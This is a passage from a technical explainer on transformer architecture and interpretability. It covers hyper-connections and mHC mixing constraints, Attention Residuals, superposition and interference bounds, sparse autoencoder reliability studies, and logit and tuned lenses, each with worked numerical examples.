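Another approach is to stop putting everything into one sum. Hyper-connections, introduced by Zhu and colleagues in 2024, keep $n$ residual streams at each position instead of one. As Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write it, a step computes

$$X_{l+1} = H^{res}_l X_l + (H^{post}_l)^T F_l(H^{pre}_l X_l)$$

$X_l$ is a matrix with one stream per row. The read weights $H^{pre}_l$ combine the $n$ streams into a single vector, and the attention or MLP step $F_l$ processes that vector as usual. The write weights $H^{post}_l$ determine how much of the output goes to each stream. The $n \times n$ matrix $H^{res}_l$ mixes the old streams together. All these weights are learned, and they partly depend on the current input.

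Suppose there are two streams, each step reads only from the first and writes only to the second, and the mixing matrix is the identity. The first stream then stays unchanged through any number of steps. Each step normalises only the vector it reads, so the growth of the second stream doesn't dilute the first. Hyper-connections could therefore keep an early result at full strength until a late layer uses it. The extra streams add little computation because $F_l$ still works on a single vector of the usual size.

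But when Xie and colleagues tested the parts separately, most of the benefit came from the mixing. Learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding learned read and write weights brought the total reduction to only 0.027.

The mixing also causes the design's main problem. The old streams are multiplied by each mixing matrix in turn, and nothing keeps the product of these matrices near the identity. If each of 60 matrices amplified a signal by 14%, the product would amplify it about 2,600 times. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times, and the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps. Altered skip paths in image networks had earlier caused the same kind of problem.

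### Mixing without amplification

Xie and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) as a remedy. They require each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to one. To get such a matrix, they make all entries positive with an exponential function and then rescale the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. A simple example is

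$$H^{res} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the first stream holds 3.0 units along the sport direction and the second holds none, one step of mixing gives 2.7 and 0.3. The total is still 3.0. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are doubly stochastic too, so this remains true at any depth. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest amplification fell from almost 3,000 to about 1.6. (It isn't exactly 1 because 20 rounds of rescaling give only an approximate result.)

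The mHC model ended with a loss 0.021 lower than the same model with ordinary skip connections, so it gave the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. It scored 53.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 63.4 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 46.7 and 59.0 for the model with ordinary skip connections. Hyper-connections without the mHC constraint scored almost as high, at 53.2 and 63.0, so the constraint contributed more to stability than to these scores.

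The overhead of using several streams comes mostly from moving data. For each dimension of the stream, an ordinary skip connection reads or writes three numbers per step, while four streams read or write about 34 if the code is not optimised. With optimised code, training with mHC took 6.7% longer.

The constraint has a less obvious cost for memory. In the example, the difference between the two streams shrinks from 3.0 to 2.4 in one step, and each further step multiplies it by 0.8. After 10 steps the streams hold 1.66 and 1.34 units. After 30 they are practically equal. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, prove that this happens in general. The average of the streams behaves exactly like an ordinary residual stream, whereas one step of mixing multiplies the differences between streams by at most

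$$1 - n \min_{ij} H_{ij}$$

For the matrix above, this is $1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. With four streams and a smallest entry of 0.02, it is 0.92, which leaves at most 8% of the differences after 30 steps. The sport component would survive only in the average, mixed with the contributions of the other streams. Any protection from the extra streams is therefore temporary if the mixing matrices have no entries near zero.

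Li and colleagues use this result to explain why, in the model trained by Xie and colleagues, the combined mixing over 30 or more steps was close to a plain average. All entries of the combined matrix were between about 0.17 and 0.35, where 0.25 would be perfectly even. The bound is not useful for matrices near the identity, because they have entries close to zero. We therefore have to measure whether a trained model keeps its streams apart.

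### What DeepSeek's four streams do

DeepSeek has since used mHC in its DeepSeek-V4 models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers with four streams each. They recorded the read, write and mixing weights on web text, then changed some of them to see the effect.

A typical step used only about two of the four streams, and which ones changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were dominant in 32 of the 44 reading steps in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 were dominant in 36 of the 42 in the second half. The four streams started as identical copies, but after the first layer their average cosine similarity was 0.40, so they did not just duplicate one another.

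Mixing took place mainly in the first half. From layer 22 on, the mixing matrices were close to the identity, so each stream mostly carried its own contents forward. If mixing were spread evenly over streams and steps, the figures that Zhao and colleagues report would leave about 36% of the differences between streams intact across the second half, compared with about 0.3% across the first. The mixing is uneven, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that separate storage could last for about 20 layers in the second half and far fewer in the first.

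The interventions show which parts the trained model depends on. The table gives the change in perplexity on web text (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) and the average score on six benchmarks.

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.16 | 84.2% |
| no mixing in layers 22–42 | +1.9% | 84.3% |
| no mixing in layers 0–21 | +41.4% | – |
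| no mixing in any layer | +42.3% | 80.9% |
| fixed average mixing in layers 0–21 | +0.2% | 84.0% |
| read from the top three streams only | +2.4% | 83.8% |
| read from the top two streams only | +12.1% | 81.3% |
| write to the top three streams only | +2.7% | 84.2% |
| write to the top two streams only | +14.0% | 77.6% |

So the model depends heavily on early mixing, but hardly on adjusting that mixing to each token. It can also do without the least-used stream at each step, but not the two least-used. In the last row, most of the drop in the score came from GSM8K, which fell from 95.8% to 58.2%.

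The dominant streams change at mid-depth, as they would if the model kept early results in streams 0 and 1 while its late layers worked mainly in the other two. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require identifying the early features in the little-used streams and checking whether removing those features affects the late layers.

The finding also may not hold for other models. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hyper-connection models with 120 and 360 million parameters that relied mostly on a single stream. Designers also seem unsure how much of the design they need. Tencent's Hy4-preview keeps four streams but fixes the mixing to the identity, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses four branches with input-dependent gates. The 41% rise in perplexity came from removing the mixing after training. A model trained without mixing can learn to route information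 in other ways, so the figure may not apply to Hy4-preview.

### Letting each layer weight the earlier outputs

Hyper-connections still add outputs together within each stream. Attention Residuals, a design by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keeps the outputs separate and makes a new combination of them for each step. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the design as a remedy for dilution, which it attributes to the fixed weight of one that a pre-norm transformer gives every output.

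Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of step $i$. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the method, the input to step $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(q_l^T\, \mathrm{norm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp(q_l^T\, \mathrm{norm}(v_j))}$$

This is attention across depth instead of across positions. The query $q_l$ is a learned vector that stays the same for all texts, but the weights still depend on the text because the earlier outputs do. Suppose there are ten earlier vectors, and the output of step 3 gets a score of 3 while the others get 0. Its weight is then $e^3 / (e^3 + 9) \approx 0.69$, and each of the others gets about 0.03. These weights don't depend on how many steps ago step 3 happened.

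Keeping the outputs separate also prevents a loss that larger weights can't repair. If two layers write 3.0 and −2.0 along the same direction, an ordinary stream keeps only the sum, 1.0. With Attention Residuals, a later step can give most of its weight to the first output and little to the second, and so recover a value close to 3.0. However, each output has only one weight for all its dimensions, so a step can't take the sport component from an output without the rest of that output.

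Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released with this design, has 93 layers and therefore 186 steps, each of which produces a vector of 7,168 numbers at every position. To store fewer vectors, the model uses a variant called Block Attention Residuals. Outputs within a block of consecutive steps are added together as in an ordinary residual stream, and the attention across depth covers only the embedding, the sums of the completed blocks and the running sum of the current one. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has eight blocks, so the attention at each step covers at most nine vectors. Each block contains about 12 layers, and their outputs can still cancel when they are added together.

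The overhead is small. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka cites the model's technical report for figures of about 4% in training and 2% in inference.

Chen and colleagues tested the design in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than the baseline on all the tasks they evaluated, and its outputs and gradients were more even in size across the layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the block version, with only four layers in each block. In trial models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the loss fell by about 0.017 and the score on English GSM8K problems rose by 4.9 points.

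Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the method improved on ordinary skip connections at 220 million parameters but did worse at 7.6 billion, with a perplexity of 18.58 against the baseline's 17.43. However, they tested their own reimplementation, which attends over the stream's state after each block, whereas *Depth Memory* and Su both describe the original as attending over the separate outputs. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original, but it does show that the choice of what to store matters. Because each state contains all the earlier ones, the states look much alike, and in the deep layers the largest attention weight was only about 0.2.

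Luo and colleagues' own version attends over the changes between states and adds the result to an ordinary residual stream. It reached a perplexity of 16.00 at 7.6 billion parameters. The runs were short, at about 1.3 billion tokens, so the ranking might change with longer training.

### What the gains show about the ordinary stream

If an ordinary stream already gave late layers everything they could use from early ones, choosing among early outputs should not help. The gains could therefore mean that useful results get lost or become too faint. The learned weights partly fit this view. In a 24-layer model with 0.5 billion parameters, Su found that the last read spread its weight over the equivalent of 19 of the 49 available vectors, so it used older outputs but did not weight them all equally. Flecto's *Attention Residuals* (2026), an online summary of the Kimi Team's paper, describes a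 strong preference for the output just before, with some weight on the embedding at every depth and a few selective links to distant layers.

Su's experiments also contain the best evidence for a different explanation, that a design can lower the loss by changing how training proceeds. Ordinary skip connections gave a loss of 2.997, and Block Attention Residuals with eight blocks lowered it to 2.973. Su then computed the attention scores from only 128 of the 1,024 entries of each normalised vector, and the loss fell further, to 2.943. This restricted model is equivalent to the unrestricted one with most entries of each query fixed at zero, so the unrestricted model has access to the same earlier outputs and could have represented exactly the same solution. The second improvement, which is larger than the first, must therefore come from how training proceeds.

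The first improvement may come partly from the same source. Chen and colleagues report that their design makes gradients more even, and this could help every layer learn, whether or not late layers retrieve anything from early ones.

Access to individual outputs also seems to add little. Su's version with all outputs stored separately reached a loss of 2.972, almost the same as the 2.973 of the version with eight blocks, each the sum of six outputs. If summing destroyed much that later layers need, the version without sums should have done clearly better. In the Kimi Team's own comparison, as Flecto summarises it, the separate version had an advantage, but it shrank to 0.001 at the largest size. Both comparisons used small models, and summing might lose more in a deeper model with larger blocks.

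KEEL makes the inference from lower loss to better preservation harder still. It improved on pre-norm even though it normalises the stream itself after each addition, which is the step that shrinks early writes in the post-norm design. (Its modified skip path may offset this.)

The gains are good evidence that adding every output with a weight of one is not the best way to build a deep transformer. They are weaker evidence that ordinary transformers lose results they need, because loss and benchmark scores don't measure what a layer retrieves. A more direct test would be to trace one known intermediate result, such as the seven in (3 + 4) * 2, through two models that differ only in their skip connections, and compare how much removing it changes the outputs of late layers.

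## How superposition packs many features into one vector

Elhage and colleagues calculated that, at the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, as do the neurons in later layers. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, about 410,000 neurons write to it before that point and just as many read from it afterward. If every neuron needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a quarter of the neurons in the first layer would use up the whole space.

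Neurons that add information about the same thing can share a direction, so a model doesn't need 410,000 directions. But it probably needs more than the 4,096 that can be exactly perpendicular, because texts mention far more people, places and ideas than that. Superposition fits in more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. As a result, other active features add a false signal, called interference, to the reading of each feature.

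### How much interference, and how many directions

In two dimensions, three directions can be at most 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses three such directions to store colours: red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Each colour's reading is the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's direction. If only one colour is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so setting negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. Red and green together give readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right colours come out at half strength. If all three are present in equal amounts, they cancel to (0, 0), and white looks the same as black.

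In high-dimensional spaces, even random directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose we toss a coin to set each entry of two $d$-dimensional vectors to either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. Both vectors have length one, and their dot product is the sum of $d$ terms, each $+1/d$ or $-1/d$. Because the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum typically has a size of about $\sqrt{d} \times 1/d = 1/\sqrt{d}$. For 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

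Now suppose that $k$ features are active, each with a strength of 1. The reading for one feature includes its overlap with each of the others. These overlaps also have random signs, so together they have a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{k} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

With 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, an active feature typically reads as 1 ± 0.11 and an inactive one as 0 ± 0.11.

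To find out how many directions fit, we can fix the largest overlap we are willing to accept, $\epsilon$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound, by which two random vectors of this kind overlap by more than $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most $2\exp(-d\epsilon^2/2)$. Among $n$ vectors there are just under $n^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than $n^2 \exp(-d\epsilon^2/2)$. If we choose

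$$n = \exp\left(\frac{d\epsilon^2}{4}\right)$$

the expected number is less than one, so at least one choice of $n$ vectors has no such pair. Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, an informal note by a mathematician, arrives at the same formula.

In 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1, and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ with overlaps below 0.2. All 410,000 neurons could have their own directions if we allowed overlaps up to about 0.11. The formula gives only a minimum, which is far too low for small overlaps. For overlaps below 0.05 it gives 13 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones exist.

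### Why only a few features can be active at once

Because the number of available directions grows exponentially, the main limit is how many features are active at once. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and 410,000 features with random directions, and a layer treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. If the interference is normally distributed, we can estimate how many inactive features the layer would wrongly treat as present.

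| Active features | Typical interference | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | practically none |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 280 |
| 500 | 0.35 | about 31,000 |

With 500 active features, the layer would also miss about 38 of them. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive almost all the time. If 50 of 410,000 features are active at a typical token, the average feature is active at about one token in 8,000.

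In a real model, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions only if each new feature is rarer than the ones before. If each feature is instead active at a fixed share $p$ of tokens, a model with $n$ features has on average $k = pn$ of them active at once. The interference in $d$ dimensions is then $\sqrt{pn/d}$, so to keep it constant, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

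### Storing is linear, but clean recovery is not

To store features in superposition, the model simply adds each active feature's direction, multiplied by its strength, to the residual stream. Recovering the features is the subject of compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a long list of numbers from fewer measurements when nearly all of the numbers are zero.

One classical method finds the list of strengths that produces the observed vector and has the smallest sum of absolute values. In the colour example, a dark red (1/3 red, no green, no blue) and a salmon colour (1 red, 2/3 green, 2/3 blue) both produce the vector (1/3, 0). The sums are 1/3 and 7/3, so the method picks dark red. The method recovers the right colour as long as the colours are sparse. Garg and colleagues cite the general result that, with well-chosen directions, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough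 to exactly recover any combination of $k$ active features out of $m$.

However, this method requires solving an optimisation problem, while a transformer layer starts by taking dot products. Garg and colleagues proved that dot products alone need about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions to work for every possible combination of $k$ active features, and that no choice of directions does much better. The $k$ is squared because, in the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign and add up. To keep the total error below 0.5, each overlap has to be below $0.5/k$, and halving the permitted overlap requires four times as many dimensions. With 410,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.11, this guarantee covers only four active features.

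The worst case is rare, though. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026), a single-author preprint, requires success with high probability on any given combination instead of certain success on all of them. About $k \log m$ dimensions are enough for this. In the example above, the bound covers 28 active features if we accept a 1% chance that any reading is off by 0.5 or more. The bound is conservative, as the table suggests. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features, the normal distribution predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

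Dot products leave some interference in every reading. A threshold can remove it, but the result shows only whether a feature is present, not exactly how strong it is. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a readout that takes the dot products, subtracts a small amount and sets negative results to zero, which is roughly what a layer of neurons does. They prove that with suitable directions, this readout identifies the active features in almost all combinations if the number of active features is at most on the order of $d/\log n$, where $n$ is the total number of features. The limit is on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ if the readout must work for every combination. Their model assumes that each feature is either 0 or 1, because otherwise a very weak feature would look just like interference.

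A layer can also read a feature along a different direction from the one used to write it. Suppose "about cats" has the write direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. A layer that reads "about cats" along (1, −0.75) gets 1 from the cat direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 from the happy direction. Garg and colleagues prove that features can in principle have very similar write directions, as long as each read direction is nearly perpendicular to the write directions of all the other features. But this requires longer vectors. If all the vectors have a length close to one, the write directions must also be nearly perpendicular to each other.

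### The toy model

These results show that superposition is possible, but not that training leads to it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, where column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. It then tries to reconstruct the list with the same matrix, in one of two ways:

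$$\text{linear: } x' = W^T W x + b \qquad\qquad \text{ReLU: } x' = \max(0,\; W^T W x + b)$$

ReLU is the usual name for the function max(0, ·). Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the importance $I_i$ of the feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In the main experiment, the networks had to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. The linear network always gave the five most important features a dimension each and left out the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first by placing some of the less important features in pairs with exactly opposite directions. With greater sparsity, the more important features also began to share dimensions, and the arrangements became more complicated.

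The opposite pairs show why the ReLU matters. Suppose the network stores two features in one dimension, with the directions 1 and −1. If only the first is active, $h$ is 1 and the readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both values are correct. The same works if only the second is active. If both are active, they cancel and the network loses both. Edmonds compares the expected squared error of storing the pair with that of storing one feature and ignoring the other. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$, the error is $2p^2$ for the pair and $p$ for the single feature. At $p = 0.05$, this is 0.005 against 0.05. The linear network can't benefit from the pair because it has no ReLU to remove the −1.

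Elhage and colleagues explain the role of sparsity in the same way. When features are very sparse, most inputs have no more than one active feature. For these inputs, the ReLU removes all negative interference without adding error, and a slightly negative bias $b$ also removes small positive interference.

They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature had to itself:

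$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. A feature in an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and one in a triangle like the three colours has $D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$. The trained features' values of $D_i$ clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

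The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the toy network's inputs were designed to be sparse, independent features, and its only task was to reconstruct them. A language model has to predict the next token, and nobody has a list of its true features.

### Features that occur together

In real text, many features occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of ReLU network more realistic inputs. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and listed which ones appeared in each stretch of text. The network then had to compress these lists.

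Interference can help when words tend to appear together. Suppose the network stores "Christmas" with a shorter vector, so it contributes only 0.5 to its own reading, and gives "December" a direction that adds another 0.5. If a text contains both words, the reading for "Christmas" is the correct 1. Prieto and colleagues found that their networks relied on this kind of interference most when they had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Related words formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Researchers had already found such clusters and circles in language models, but the toy model with independent features doesn't predict them.

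The formula $\sqrt{k/d}$ may therefore overestimate the harm from interference in ordinary text. The disadvantage appears when features occur in unusual combinations. In a text about Christmas in July, Vompa's example, "December" contributes nothing, so the reading for "Christmas" in the example above is only 0.5. An early result that doesn't fit its context could be harder to read than one that does.

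### Looking for the features of real models

The main evidence from real language models comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a large number of a model's internal vectors. It rewrites each vector $x$ in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

The list $z$ has many more entries than $x$, often 32 times as many. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible, and some versions also penalise the sum of the entries of $z$. For the stream (1.0, 3.0) from the first section, an ideal dictionary would return 3.0 for "about sport", 1.0 for "is a surname" and zero for everything else.

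Researchers then look at the texts in which each entry is active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early studies of small transformers found entries for DNA sequences and legal terms, and that later ones extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. If a vector with a few thousand dimensions contains tens of thousands of separate, meaningful features, it holds them in superposition. However, researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so we can't tell from the number of entries alone how many features the model has.

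Korznikov and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data whose true features were known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, which served as the features, with an average of 20 active in each vector. They gave each autoencoder a dictionary with exactly as many entries as there were features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

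This was a hard test because, by the formula above, 20 active features in 100 dimensions cause interference of about 0.45, four times as much as 50 features in 4,096 dimensions. Dictionaries may do better on real models, but the result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right features.

The team also trained autoencoders on two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with versions in which they had partly fixed the weights at random values. On the standard measures the restricted versions came close:

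| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that good scores on these measures don't guarantee that a dictionary is correct. Trained dictionaries could still be better than random ones, because even one restricted version could learn a lot about the model's features. In that version, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions typically overlaps with a given feature by only about 0.09. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the overlap to about 0.67.

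### What the dictionaries leave out

An explained variance of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. If a vector were made up of 50 equally strong, nearly perpendicular features, the unexplained part would be equivalent to seven or eight of them.

Some of the missing part is probably due to rare features, which the autoencoders in the synthetic test mostly failed to find. Vompa suggests that interference is another source, because a standard autoencoder reads all its features in a single step, like any other linear readout. If a feature with a strength of 5 and another with a strength of 1 overlap by 0.2, the weak one reads as 2.0. A method that works in several steps would first read the strong feature as 5.2, subtract that amount along its direction and read again, which gives 0.96 for the weak one. Vompa found that methods which subtract the strongest feature first work well on vectors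 from language models, where a few features are much stronger than the rest. He also cites a proof that transformers can carry out such multi-step methods, so a model could in principle use features that a standard autoencoder can't separate. The proof doesn't show whether trained models do this.

A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost it.

### Do the dictionaries show the model's own features?

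A more basic objection is that the dictionary depends on how researchers train it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With a dictionary of 131,000 entries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same across runs. They concluded that a dictionary is useful for describing the vectors but is not a complete list of the features the model uses.

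Runs may differ partly because some features, such as the circle of months, are not single directions. A dictionary could cover the circle with four directions (north, east, south and west) and describe a point in the north-east as north plus east. It could equally well use four directions turned by 45 degrees, so that the same point needs only one. Two runs might end up with different sets and share no directions, even though they describe the same circle.

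The largest study of this problem supports this explanation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. They counted a feature as found again if another run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but as a group they covered similar parts of the space. This agreement is fairly loose, because those parts are large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole.

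To see which features matter most for the model's predictions, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction and left out some of the features. They left out four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but leaving out the stable ones still harmed next-token prediction much more. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. So the part of the dictionary that depends on chance seems to be less important, at least in GPT-2.

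Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the stronger view that models have a definite set of basic features. They argue that a small dictionary should contain the most common features, and that larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. An efficient dictionary would not replace "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single entry for trees on sidewalks, because describing a tree in a forest would then take two entries, one of them to subtract the sidewalk. To test this, they trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with about 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

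This fits the other results. If common features are stable and rare ones are not, large dictionaries should match each other less closely, because more of their entries are rare. The studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different models and different parts of them. Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and don't generate text.

Agreement between dictionaries also doesn't prove that the features belong to the model. Heap and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that autoencoders gave plausible features even for transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some features that look meaningful must therefore come from regularities in the text. Interventions are a better test. Current evidence supports the view that many common features roughly correspond to directions. There is much less evidence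 about rare features, although superposition depends on most features being rare.

### Noise on every reading

Superposition increases the stream's capacity, but it doesn't protect what the stream holds. If features share the space, nearly every later write adds a little along the direction of an earlier one. When the rest of the stream has length $R$ and points in an unrelated direction, it adds noise of about $R/\sqrt{d}$ to a reading. (For $k$ features with a strength of 1, $R$ is about $\sqrt{k}$, which gives the earlier formula.)

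This makes dilution more harmful than it would be with exactly perpendicular directions. In the example based on GPT-2-XL, the sport component stayed at 3.0 while the stream's length grew from 10 to 49. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the noise on the sport reading would grow from about 0.16 to about 0.77. A threshold halfway between 0 and 3.0 would almost never be wrong at the earlier layer, but the readings of about 2.5% of inactive features would exceed it at the later layer. Larger read weights would amplify this noise along with the signal.

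A trained model can do better than this estimate. It can keep important features away from directions that later layers use heavily, and in GPT-2-XL some of the growth comes from scaling up what is already in the stream. It can also do worse if later layers write related features that are active in the same texts. The noise doesn't erase the early result, and a multi-step method might still recover it from the full vector. But a layer that reads the result with a single dot product also picks up the noise and passes some of it on in its output.

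## Which features stay readable from layer to layer

Dilution and interference make an early result harder to read, but they don't change the direction it lies along. If every layer kept "about sport" along the same direction s, one readout would work at every depth. To test how far this holds, researchers have used lenses to apply the model's own output readout to intermediate states, trained probes at one layer and tested them at another, and matched sparse autoencoder features across layers.

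### Reading the next token early

If $h_l$ is the stream after layer $l$ and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the logit lens from the first section computes the scores

$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_l)$$

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) applied this lens to GPT-2 with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" rose from below 1% before one attention step to 25% after it, so the lens shows where this prediction became readable.

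The logit lens works badly in other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

The logit lens can misread an earlier layer because later layers may add roughly the same vector to every text, and the lens leaves out this vector even though the unembedding relies on it. The same information can also lie along different directions at different depths, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. Suppose the unembedding reads "basketball" along (0, 1), but the model represents this prediction at layer 20 as (2, 0). The logit lens then reads 0. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates turns the state into (0, 2), and the reading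 becomes 2.

The tuned lens learns such a correction for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens: } W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ represents what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ translates between directions. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, this gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer. Directions that strongly affected the lens also tended to affect the model's own output disproportionately, which is some evidence that the lens reads information the model uses.

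If a prediction moves from the direction (1, 0) to (0, 1), some layer has read the first direction and written along the second. The old copy may still be in the stream, where the unembedding doesn't read it, so the need for a correction doesn't mean that anything was lost.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At layer 1, the tuned lens ranked the model's final choice first at roughly 20–33% of positions. The logit lens did so at about 1% of positions in the early layers, 3–10% in the middle layers, and 30–50% only near the end. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the final token is present early, hidden in superposition.

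I doubt the layer 1 figure shows this. A linear map can learn common word pairs such as "Barack Obama" from the embedding of the current token alone, so some of these predictions may come from the lens itself. A lens trained on the bare embeddings would show how much the first layer contributes.

Neither lens can follow a feature like "about sport" unless it bears on the next token.

### Testing a probe on another layer

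To follow a feature across layers, a researcher can train a linear probe at layer 10, apply it unchanged at layer 20, and compare it with a new probe trained at layer 20. If the old probe does as well as the new one, the feature is still readable along the old direction. If only the new probe works, the information is still there, but the stream encodes it differently.

A probe can fail at a later layer even if the feature's direction hasn't changed. Suppose that at layer 10, sport texts have a value of 3.0 along s and other texts have a value of 0, so the probe's threshold is 1.5. If later layers add 4.0 along s to every text, the values become 7.0 and 4.0. Both are above 1.5, so the old probe classifies every text as sport, even though only its threshold is wrong.

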